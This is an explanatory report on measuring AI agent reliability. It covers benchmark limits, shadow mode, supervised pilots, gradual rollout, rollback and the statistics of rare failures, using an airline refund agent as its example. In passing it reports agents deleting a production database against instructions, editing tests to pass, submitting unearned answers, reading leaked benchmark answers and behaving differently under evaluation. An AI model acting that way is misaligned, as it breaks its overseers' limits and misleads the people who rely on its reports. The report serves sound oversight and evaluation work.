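# Staged rollout and shadow deployment as checks on overstated AI agent reliability

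## Why a benchmark score can overstate an agent's reliability

Staged deployment means giving an AI agent real work in stages and checking its results at each stage before giving it more. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools. For example, it might read a customer's email, look up the booking and issue the refund. Most published figures on how well agents perform come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run it outside real use, and the headline score is usually the share of tasks the agent completed.

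A deployer, such as an airline considering an agent to handle refunds, needs to know the agent's reliability, which is the share of the airline's own cases that the agent handles correctly and within its authority. The field error rate is the share of real cases in which the agent errs. To measure it, the airline has to define an error, which would certainly include a wrong amount and may include a rude tone. The airline would also like to know which cases go wrong and how much each one costs. A benchmark score of 90% is only indirect evidence on these questions, and it often overstates the agent's reliability.

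### One success and many

If an agent succeeds in 90% of cases and its runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. So an agent with a score most people would call good will, more often than not, fail at least once in its first eight cases. For repeated runs, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

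An agent with a 90% success rate has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row only if the runs are independent, and Gupta (2025) points out in *ReliabilityBench* that repeated runs of the same task often aren't. Two agents might both score 90%, one because it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, the other because it has a 90% chance on every task. If each runs a randomly chosen task eight times, the first succeeds every time with probability 90% and the second with probability 43%. The first agent is much easier to manage, since its deployer can find the tasks it fails and route them to a person.

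Real agents fail partly at random and partly on the same tasks every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. The model passed 19.3% of single runs and passed 13.8% of the tasks on all five runs. If the runs had been independent and the tasks equally difficult, it would have passed only about 0.03% of the tasks all five times, so most of the failures were on tasks the model could not do. Yet of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar split for a GPT-5 agent that operated a computer, which solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten.

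These figures do not establish how large the overstatement is in general. Gupta claims that single-run rates overstate reliability by 20–40%, but the paper's breakdown by domain, based on a handful of tasks, shows that the success rate drops by at most 12.5 points when an agent must succeed twice instead of once.

The same multiplication happens within a single long task, where each step can go wrong. Assuming a constant error rate is probably too optimistic here. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) found that average per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. A deployer who extrapolates from short test tasks to long jobs will overestimate the agent's reliability.

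### Test tasks and the case mix

Every deployer has a case mix, the proportions in which easy, hard, common and unusual cases occur. An agent might get 98% of routine refunds right and 60% of disputed ones. It would score 94% on a benchmark where one refund in ten is disputed, but would get only 83% right at an airline where four in ten are disputed.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to narrow this gap by using 94 tasks from the work of seven companies that use agents in their core business. It kept the vague instructions and scattered documents that benchmark designers normally clean up. The best combination of early-2026 model and agent software averaged 64.41 out of 100, and results by field ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Scores also depended on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in Claude Code, a commercial coding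 agent, and 53.45 in Codex, another one. A deployer that connects a model to its own systems is, in effect, using a new combination that nobody has scored.

Small changes in test conditions can also lower an agent's score. When Gupta reworded requests and added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. That test covered only 20 tasks, with two runs per setting, and the model is now old. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports more than 200,000 runs comparing clean tasks with versions of the same tasks that contain hazards. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were present. Neither figure can be taken as a success rate in deployment, because it is an open question how often any particular deployer's cases contain such hazards.

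Rerunning a benchmark does not remove the uncertainty that comes from its choice of tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks. They calculated that a score could shift by 0.4 to 1.9 points either way if the agents repeated the same tasks, and by 3.3 to 5.5 points if they were given a different but equally reasonable set. A benchmark score can also understate reliability. The team chose these tasks because they are hard for current models, so a deployer with ordinary tickets should expect better results.

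### What the scorer accepts

A coding agent that has to make a failing test pass can fix the program or edit the test. An automatic scorer that only runs the tests will credit both, but a maintainer will reject the edited test. Vrdoljak and colleagues designed their scoring to penalize changes that a maintainer would reject. A run that altered the project's own tests could score zero, and a run that broke an essential property could not earn full marks. About one run in ten lost credit under these rules. The effect on total scores was modest, with Claude Opus 5.5 losing the most at 3.7 points.

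Sediqin and colleagues got a much harsher result when they audited passes that benchmarks had already recorded. They reran the scorer on the saved work, traced where each answer came from, compared the agent's closing claim with what had happened, and repeated the task. Only 19 of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, survived all four checks. The other passes were not necessarily wrong answers, because a pass also fails the audit if nobody can rerun its scorer offline or if a later attempt comes out differently.

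Some answers matched the reference although the agent had apparently not done the work to get them. These made up 1 of 22 recorded passes for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an answer is harmless on a benchmark because a reference exists to confirm it, but at work there is no reference to help users tell a plausible invented number from a computed one.

### Severity

Two hypothetical agents each handle 1,000 refunds and get 950 right, so both score 95%. The first makes 50 mistakes of $5 each, for a loss of $250. The second makes 49 such mistakes and once pays $50,000 to the wrong person. The $50,000 payment is a rare high-consequence failure, meaning one that is too infrequent to expect in a trial but costly enough to account for most of the total harm.

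*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The study, a February preprint later revised for a conference, is the most systematic attempt so far to measure the aspects of reliability that accuracy doesn't measure.

### Four dimensions of reliability

The Princeton team borrowed its categories from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. It split reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

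- Consistency: do repeated runs of a task end the same way, by similar steps and at similar cost? For outcomes the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give 1, and so do five failures. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.
- Robustness: does accuracy hold up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction? The score is accuracy under the disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, with a ceiling of 1.
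- Predictability: does the agent know when it is likely to be wrong? After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and the team compared the ratings with the results.
- Safety: how often does the agent break a rule, such as the one against refunding more than the customer paid, and how bad is the breach? Another language model judged this from the record of the run.

The overall reliability score averages the other three and leaves out safety. The team excluded it because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in an average.

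The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each ran five times on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web research and file handling, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (The τ-bench airline set originally had 50 tasks; earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, and accuracy rose once those were gone, so here the faulty benchmark had understated the agents.)

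Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their average success rate more accurately. But their outcomes became barely more consistent, and on GAIA they got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Most models handled broken tools well, yet several did noticeably worse when someone merely rephrased the request.

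Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Those ranges are hard to compare because the reliability scale starts high. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, and the least accurate agent in the table has better outcome consistency than ten of the fourteen others. It may be fairer to compare how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score is closed. Going from the least to the most reliable agent closes roughly 58% of that distance in reliability and 70% in accuracy. By this measure, reliability still lags accuracy, but by less than the raw ranges suggest. The comparison is between agents and doesn't measure change over time.

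The preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, until outside readers spotted the mistake. The team also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file left in their working directory or from copies online, and blocked access to both. It reports that the general trend held after both fixes. The study still uses only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and the team called the findings tentative in *New Paper*, its announcement of the preprint.

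### Models of late 2026

The newest models in the Princeton tracker (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) are clearly more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability did not improve as much. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Evidence on later models comes from other studies that use different measures.

These studies agree with Princeton's on the narrow point that agents fail at things they can do. In the tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 of the 100 tasks, but in all five runs on only 9. The corresponding counts were 36 and 15 for GPT-6 Astra, and 25 and 1 for Claude Fable 5.1. These tasks are at the edge of what the models can do, where one would expect results to vary most between runs. Results were less inconsistent on Terminal-Bench, but still uncomfortable,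 because 68 of the 180 recorded passes that Sediqin and colleagues checked turned into a failure at least once in five runs.

It is less clear whether newer versions are becoming more consistent. Sediqin and colleagues found that Opus 5.5's results varied less than Opus 5's on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam. Five runs per task also provide limited evidence for such comparisons. When the team repeated its Sonnet 4.6 experiment on 50 of the 87 tasks, the share with unstable results was 46%, compared with 25% in the first round.

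Two studies suggest that reliability is not the main thing lagging. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, all 13 models with repeated runs lost more tasks outright than to inconsistency when hazards were present. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of clean tasks on one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous versions with four attempts. That looks like inability under realistic conditions, which steadier behaviour would not fix. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research that agents have nearly mastered, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability and capability merge as accuracy nears 100%, but think most real work is far from that point. Even on CORE-Bench, the agents succeeded 93% of the time while reporting an average confidence of 32.1%, so their confidence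 was a poor guide to when a person should step in.

### Testing on the deployer's own cases

A better benchmark would shrink some of these gaps, but it would still not contain the airline's refunds (and some models behave differently when they recognise a test). Organisations that distrust the scores therefore collect their own evidence, in roughly this order of rising risk:

- In replay, they run the agent on recorded past cases and judge what it would have done.
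- In shadow mode, the agent works on live cases while the organisation records its outputs and does not use them.
- In a supervised pilot, a limited trial, a person approves each of the agent's actions before it takes effect.
- In a gradual rollout, the agent acts alone on a small share of cases, and the organisation enlarges the share or the agent's powers in steps.

A stage may end with a gate, a condition set in advance that the agent must meet before it moves on. Rollback means returning to the previous version, process or level of autonomy after a problem. Replay and shadow mode often produce an agreement rate, which is how often the agent's decision matches that of a human or an existing system. This rate can differ from how often the agent is right, since the clerk who handled the original refund may have been wrong.

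The deployer's staged rollout described above is different from a developer's staged release, in which the company that made the model gradually gives more customers access, typically to limit misuse or to catch faults before everyone can use it. The airline could get the model at the end of a careful staged release and still not know how it handles a disputed refund.

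## How shadow mode, pilots and gradual rollouts are run

Suppose an airline's clerks handle all of its 2,000 weekly refund requests, and the airline wants to hand the work to an AI agent. The agent would read each request, look up the booking, fare rules and payment history, decide on a refund, pay it, write to the customer and update the booking record. Payments, messages and record updates have effects outside the agent, unlike lookups, so the stages differ mainly in how freely the agent may take those actions.

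The airline draws up its plan before the agent sees a single case:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who judges its work | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Read old records as they stood when the request arrived | Senior clerks | Error rate within two points of the clerks' |
| Shadow mode | Read live records, with simulations in place of the tools that change anything | Senior clerks who don't know which decision is the agent's | Error rate no higher than the clerks' over four weeks, and no payment to a wrong person |
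| Supervised pilot | Propose refunds and messages, which take effect once a clerk approves | The approving clerk, with a second clerk checking a sample | Error rate no higher than the clerks', counting errors that approvers missed |
| Gradual rollout | Pay refunds of up to $200 alone, in 1% of eligible cases, then 5%, 20% and more | Senior clerks, on a random sample | At each step, no more errors or reopened cases than among the clerks' cases |

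For this airline, an error is a wrong amount, a wrong payee, a refusal of a valid claim or a false statement to the customer. The airline sets this definition and the gates early because a manager who has promised savings will be tempted to justify a 6% error rate when the limit was 5%. The plan should also state what happens after a failed gate, such as whether to repeat the stage, take one type of case away from the agent or end the rollout. The rarer the errors a gate has to rule out, the more cases it needs.

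At every stage, the log holds the request, the records the agent read, each tool call with its result, the final decision, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell later whether an update caused an error. The agent should not be able to edit the log, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

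### Replay

The airline gives the agent requests from past months, with the records as they stood on the day of each request. It has to remove everything added later, including the clerk's notes and the refund, because they contain the answer. It also has to supply the fare rules from that day, or the agent will look wrong for applying today's rules.

Replay is inexpensive, so the airline can run each case five times to see whether the agent makes the same decision each time. It can also pick out unusual cases, such as bereavement claims, which might turn up only a few times in a month of live requests. But old cases don't show how the agent handles this month's requests, or a booking system that is slow or half updated.

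### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent gets a copy of each request as it comes in, while a clerk handles the original. If the agent looks up the booking after the clerk has finished, it can read the clerk's note and repeat it, much as agents in the Princeton study could find benchmark answers in a leftover file. Giving the agent a copy of the records taken when the request arrives prevents this, but the agent then misses anything that changes while the clerk works.

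The airline then has to block or simulate the tools that pay, write and update. Blocking is simpler, but an agent whose refund tool returns an error may try again or look for another way to pay, so the airline learns how it handles a broken tool and little about how it handles refunds. A simulated tool returns a plausible confirmation and pays nothing. The simulation has to keep a record of what it has confirmed. Otherwise the agent may look up the booking afterwards, find no refund and pay a second time, an error caused by the test itself. No simulation will reproduce every unexpected problem in the real payment system, such as an expired card.

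Whichever it chooses, the airline should enforce the restriction in software rather than just tell the agent to leave the payment tool alone. As a general rule, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends access controls that make a forbidden call impossible over instructions that the agent might not follow. IMDA also recommends test conditions as close to production as possible, but tells organisations to weigh that realism against the risk of giving an agent real tools too early.

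#### Comparing the agent with the clerk

After four weeks the airline has 8,000 pairs of decisions. Suppose that agent and clerk agree in 7,360 of them, an agreement rate of 92%. The airline sends the other 640 to senior clerks, who find the following:

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Clerk right, agent wrong | 360 |
| Agent right, clerk wrong | 200 |
| Both wrong | 50 |
| Both acceptable | 30 |

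On these figures the agent made 410 errors (5.1%) and the clerks 250 (3.1%). Both numbers are too low, because agent and clerk can agree on a wrong answer, for example when both rely on an outdated page of fare rules. The airline also has the judges check 400 randomly chosen agreements. If 8 of these are wrong, the rate is 2%, which suggests about 147 shared errors among the 7,360 agreements. This raises the estimated error rates to about 7.0% for the agent and 5.0% for the clerks. The estimate of shared errors is rough because it rests on eight cases, but without it the airline would have missed more than a third of the clerks' errors.

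The judging has to be blind, because a judge who knows which decision came from a colleague will tend to side with the colleague, or with the agent if the department already favors it. The agent's writing style may identify it even when names are removed, so the airline can reduce both decisions to the same form (amount, payee, fare rule applied, facts stated to the customer) and show them in random order, along with the evidence that was available at the time. Two judges decide separately, and a third settles any disagreement.

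With an error rate of 7% against 5%, the agent fails its gate. If most of its errors concern partly used tickets, the airline could leave those tickets to the clerks or fix the agent. Either way, the airline needs new requests for the next attempt, because an agent adjusted until it gets last month's cases right will do well on them whether or not it handles other cases any better.

The clearest published description of shadow runs for agents is in vendor documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, titled *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*. It describes running a new version of an agent on mirrored live requests beside the version already in use, which is slightly different from comparing an agent with human clerks. AWS recommends comparing the meaning of the outputs instead of their exact wording, and any comparison with clerks needs this too. The documentation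 includes no figures on how many faults such runs catch.

### The customer who never answers

The biggest limitation of shadow mode is that the customer never reacts to the agent. For example, suppose a customer writes that she missed her flight because she was ill, and the clerk asks for a medical certificate. The agent, working on a copy of the case, writes that illness always entitles her to a full refund, which is false. She replies to the clerk with the certificate, so the test doesn't show how she would have responded to the agent's mistake.

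The airline now has two options, and neither is good. It can give the agent the clerk's side of the conversation and the customer's real reply, then ask for the next step. This replaces the agent's false promise with the clerk's correct question. It tests single replies well, but not whether the agent would have noticed its mistake, repeated it, or paid out to honor the promise. Or the airline can let the agent's own conversation continue, with another language model playing the customer. Errors can then build up as they would in real use, but the simulated customer may be more patient, literal or honest than the airline's real customers.

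A low error rate per reply can hide a much higher error rate per conversation. If the agent makes a mistake in 3% of its replies when the conversation so far is correct, the chance of at least one mistake over five replies is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. If agents recover from mistakes as rarely as they did in *How Fast Do Agents Rot*, most conversations with a mistake will end badly.

For the same reason, there is no data on complaints about the agent, reopened cases, disputed payments or attempts to cheat it. The agent may also notice that its tools are not real. A payment system that never declines a card, for example, is a fairly strong sign. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour while someone is evaluating them.

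How much of an agent's work shadow mode can test depends on the job. It tests nearly all the work of an agent that sorts incoming mail into categories, since each item needs only one output, but it misses most of the work of an agent that negotiates with upset travellers, because the travellers never see the agent's replies and so can't respond to them.

### The supervised pilot

In the pilot, the agent works on real cases, but only for customers in one country, and a clerk must approve every payment and message before it is sent. The clerk sees the request, the evidence and the agent's proposal, and can approve, edit or reject the proposal. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper without field data, calls this pattern "prepare-and-approve". It places the pattern at level 3 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5 and describes it as the main target for processes of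 medium complexity in smaller companies.

In the pilot, customers reply to messages the agent wrote, which provides some of the reactions missing from shadow mode. The pilot also shows which proposals clerks reject, how long approval takes and whether the arrangement saves any work. The log now also includes the clerk's verdict, any edits, the reason and the time spent.

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear about the risk, and letting people edit a complicated plan instead of only accepting or refusing it. For high-risk actions, it suggests asking the approver for a written justification. It also suggests showing the agent's confidence score. This seems more doubtful, because confidence matched results badly on CORE-Bench, and a clerk who relied on the score might check the wrong cases.

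A low rejection rate can mean that the agent is good or that the clerks have stopped reading. IMDA recommends tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, since rare overrides and very fast approvals may both be signs of rubber-stamping. The airline can test whether clerks are checking proposals by mixing in some that it knows are wrong, with a lock that prevents payment if a clerk approves one. Suppose clerks reject 30 of 1,000 real proposals and catch 30 of 50 planted errors. If they catch real errors at the same 60% rate, and if every rejection was justified, about 50 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong and 20 of those went out to customers. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's own, the airline will underestimate how many real errors clerks miss.

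Even a well-run pilot shows how the agent and the clerk perform together, not how the agent performs alone. When a clerk corrects a message in the first exchange, the rest of the conversation proceeds from the correction, so errors that would have built up from the original message never appear. Clerks also tend to be more careful in a small trial that management is watching than after a year of approving the same kind of refund.

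#### From approval to sampling

Approving every action takes a lot of the clerk's time, and at some point the benefit no longer justifies it. The airline can relax this requirement in two steps. First, the agent acts without prior approval, and a clerk reviews each case the same day. Once the clerk finds few errors, they review only a random sample.

The sample has to be random because complaints would mostly reveal underpayments. A customer who gets $80 too much usually won't write in. The airline may still want to review a larger share of the large refunds, for instance by checking every refund above $500 and a random 5% of the rest. Each error in the 5% sample then counts as 20 when the airline estimates the total number of errors.

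Dayos, a company that sells automation software, gives an example of matching supervision to risk in one of IMDA's case studies. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was practical:

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent without an engineer. The person who asked confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
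- About 30%, such as failed connections between systems, need an engineer's approval before the agent acts.
- The remaining 10%, such as security changes, are off limits to the agent.

The case study reports licence savings of $121,000 a year but no error rate from the audits, so it shows how a company can arrange supervision but not how well that supervision works.

### Gradual rollout

Gradual rollout comes from ordinary software. Companies that run large websites often release a new version to a small share of users first and watch for problems before releasing it to everyone. They call this a canary release. The method suits faults that software can detect, such as crashes and slow pages. But when a refund agent pays the wrong person, its log shows a successful payment, and someone has to read the case to find the error. People therefore keep checking a sample of cases throughout the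 rollout.

#### Who gets the agent

The airline first decides which requests are eligible, such as refunds of up to $200 that go back to the card used for the booking. Software then assigns a random 1% of these to the agent. If clerks chose the cases, they would hand over the easy ones, and the agent would look more reliable than it is. Random assignment also makes the remaining requests a fair comparison group, so the airline can see whether the agent's customers reopen cases or dispute payments more often than the clerks' customers do. It should assign requests by customer, not by message, so that nobody gets one answer from the agent and another from a clerk.

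If 1,200 requests a week are eligible, a 1% rollout covers 12 of them. That is enough to reveal a broken connection to the payment system but far too few to measure an error rate. Teams therefore use the first step to check for serious faults and measure the error rate at larger shares.

Each rollout step should last at least as long as errors take to come to light. A customer may take four weeks to notice and dispute a wrong payment. If the airline doubles the agent's share every week, the share will be 16 times larger by the time the first week's errors surface.

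#### Limits on what it can do

A limit per refund is not enough, because an agent stuck in a loop can make fifty payments of $200. The airline also limits the daily total and allows only one refund per booking, and the payment system enforces both rules. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a stricter version in another of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly payroll run, its human resources director issues the payroll agent an authorisation for that run only. The authorisation lists the records the agent may use and caps the bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

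The rollout is the first stage at which the airline can measure the agent's error rate in the field when it acts alone, and see the errors that build up over a conversation. The rate applies only to eligible cases, so it doesn't cover refunds of $2,000 or disputes that the airline kept for its clerks. It may also change as the agent handles a larger share of requests, because people adapt. A fraudster who discovers a phrase that makes the agent pay can seldom use it when the agent handles 1% of requests, but the phrase becomes worth sharing when the agent handles most of them. A small trial will also probably miss a rare failure with serious consequences.

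### Rollback

The airline decides in advance what will stop the agent. The trigger might be one payment to someone other than the original payer, a daily total far above normal, or a run of failed tool calls. An automatic trigger works at night and without a manager's approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend triggers that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. IMDA suggests matching the response to the risk, so that a minor alert waits for a scheduled review and a serious one halts the agent until a person reviews the alert. If no approver is reachable, the default should be to refuse the action.

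The airline's fallback depends on the fault. If an update caused it, restoring the previous version may be enough, if the supplier still offers the old model. If the agent was never good enough, the airline has to reduce its authority, perhaps by requiring approval for every action again, or give the work back to the clerks. Giving the work back requires clerks who still know how to do it. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills as agents take over, and that an organisation may then be unable to run a critical process by hand when the agent fails.

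The airline also needs a plan for cases in progress, because when the trigger fires, the agent may have promised a refund that it has not yet paid. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a similar problem when it updated its research agent. It ran the old and new versions side by side and shifted traffic gradually, so that agents in the middle of a task could finish. The airline can't let a faulty agent finish, so a clerk has to take over the open cases from a list that marks what the agent has promised.

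#### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version of an agent changes what it does next but doesn't undo what it has already done. An airline whose agent refunds the wrong person can ask for the money back, but that person can refuse. Emails can't be unsent, and deleted records can be restored only if there is a recent enough backup.

Suppose an update makes the airline's agent send one refund in ten to the wrong person. The agent pays 150 refunds a day, averaging $100, and the airline notices after three days. By then the agent has made 45 wrong payments worth $4,500, and rolling back the update does not recover the money.

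The remedy is to make actions reversible before the agent takes them. The airline can hold each refund before releasing it to the bank, and it can mark records as deleted while keeping them for a month. The hold has to last longer than the airline takes to notice a fault. A one-day hold would have stopped only the last day's 15 wrong payments, while a three-day hold would have stopped all 45. Because holds make customers wait, the airline has a reason to hold small refunds for less time than large ones.

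After an update, the agent should also repeat some of the earlier stages. IMDA recommends deciding beforehand which changes trigger a review, with a light check for a small edit to the instructions and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. If the airline changed the model, it would repeat replay and shadow mode, comparing the updated agent with both the current agent and the clerks.

### Official guidance on incremental deployment

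Both official documents recommend widening an agent's role in steps. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call this progressive deployment, and advise organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks, increase access and autonomy in phases, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also describe a fictional purchasing agent with broad permissions. Its owner reviewed them only at the initial deployment, so an attacker who compromised a minor tool could later approve payments. Each gate would be a natural time for the refund airline to repeat that review.

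IMDA suggests controlling a rollout by limiting who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. Its main example is GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which introduced two coding agents in October 2025. In the first phase, only GovTech's own staff could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published this version of its guidance in May 2026, extends them to developers in other agencies and then to contractors. GovTech found that constant approval requests were tiring users, so it let them run some commands inside a sealed environment without approving each one.

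This advice conflicts with good measurement. IMDA proposes starting with trained or experienced users, which limits the damage, but such users will also notice more of the agent's mistakes and give it clearer instructions, so their results will make the agent look more reliable than it would be with other users. An organisation can accept the restriction and still assign cases at random within the group, as long as it treats each wider group as a new test. Neither document's advice on gradual deployment mentions random assignment or shadow mode, or gives numbers for a gate. GovTech's case study does not report what result allowed the second phase to start.

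Neither document offers measured error rates to show that deployment in steps works better than the alternatives. The advice rests on expert judgment and on organisations' accounts of their own projects. Research has not yet provided this evidence either. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that controlled evaluations were common, while evidence from sustained operation was more limited.

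Read strictly, the guidance might not allow the refund agent to act alone at all. The six agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and this one reads payment histories. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should have human approval, though elsewhere it describes requiring approval only above a set amount. Koch and Wellbrock rule out "autonomous high-value payments" as a starting point. A $200 limit with a three-day hold arguably satisfies Koch and Wellbrock and the looser version of IMDA's advice. It would be harder to reconcile with the six agencies' advice, unless the airline also kept the payment histories from the agent and had a separate program check them.

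## How many cases a stage needs to rule out a rare failure

One condition of the airline's gate for shadow mode is that the agent makes no payment to a wrong person in four weeks. Even if the agent handles all 8,000 requests without such an error, its true error rate could still be about 1 in 2,700. At 104,000 requests a year, that is roughly 39 payments to the wrong person. The airline can do this short calculation before deciding how long a stage should last.

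### What a clean run rules out

Suppose an agent commits some kind of failure in a share p of cases, and what happens in one case has no bearing on the next. It gets through a single case cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p they can't rule out solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

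p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n unless n is very small. The last column of the table assumes that the agent handles 12 refunds a week, as in the 1% step of the airline's rollout.

| Clean cases | 95% upper limit | As odds | Time needed at 12 cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1 in 7 | 2 weeks |
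| 250 | 1.2% | 1 in 84 | 21 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 334 | 83 weeks |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | about 480 years |

So a clean review of 250 cases, the number in one Utah pilot, doesn't rule out a failure in every hundredth case.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit. Calculating that chance requires a prior, which is a judgment made before the test about how likely different failure rates are, and much of the dispute over rare failures is about which priors are acceptable.

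One failure in 1,000 cases raises the limit to about 0.47%, and three raise it to about 0.77%. To show a failure rate below 0.3%, a deployer who sees one failure needs about 1,580 cases instead of 1,000.

Requiring a stage to finish without a failure can also reject good agents. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the airline needs about 30,000 cases with no failures. An agent with a tenth of that failure rate, 1 in 100,000, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in those cases. If the airline wants a good agent to pass, it has to allow a failure or two and run a longer test.

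### A pilot that misses most of the cost

Suppose an agent makes a $50 error in 2% of cases and a $1 million error in 1 in 10,000. The small errors cost $1 per case on average and the large ones $100, so the large errors cause 99% of the harm.

A pilot of 1,000 cases cannot give an estimate of the cost of errors that is close to the truth. The deployer sees about 20 small errors, and the chance of seeing no large error is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. In nine pilots out of ten, the deployer will therefore estimate that errors cost about $1 per case, when the true figure is $101. In the rest, at least one large error occurs, and the estimate is $1,000 per case or more, roughly ten times too high.

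The upper limit is less misleading but not much help. After 1,000 cases without a large error, the deployer still can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would cost an average of $3,000 per case. Showing that large errors cost no more overall than small ones would require a rate below 1 in a million, and it takes 3 million cases without a large error to establish that. Meanwhile, people will focus on the 20 small errors because they can see them. Halving those errors would save 50 cents per case.

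### The infeasibility results

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. The expected wait for the first failure would be more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

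The two NASA engineers then asked whether a team could reach the target faster by repairing each fault it found and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment in which the failure probability per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs, and just finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Faults found later are rarer, so each one takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less.

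In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Their best-known result concerns a program that has not failed at all. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

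t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion clean hours must first observe a billion. The formula also applies to cases, so a deployer with 1,000 clean cases and no other knowledge should expect an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its maker would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock stressed that this is a minimum, since it assumes the cars cause no deaths. Estimating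 a death rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 96 failures is useful for common errors too. An airline whose agent errs in 5% of refunds would see 96 errors in about 1,900 cases, so it can measure that rate well with a month of data. Measuring an error that happens once in 10,000 cases with the same precision takes 960,000 cases. Kalra and Paddock similarly found that a few million miles are enough to test claims about injuries and crashes, but not deaths.

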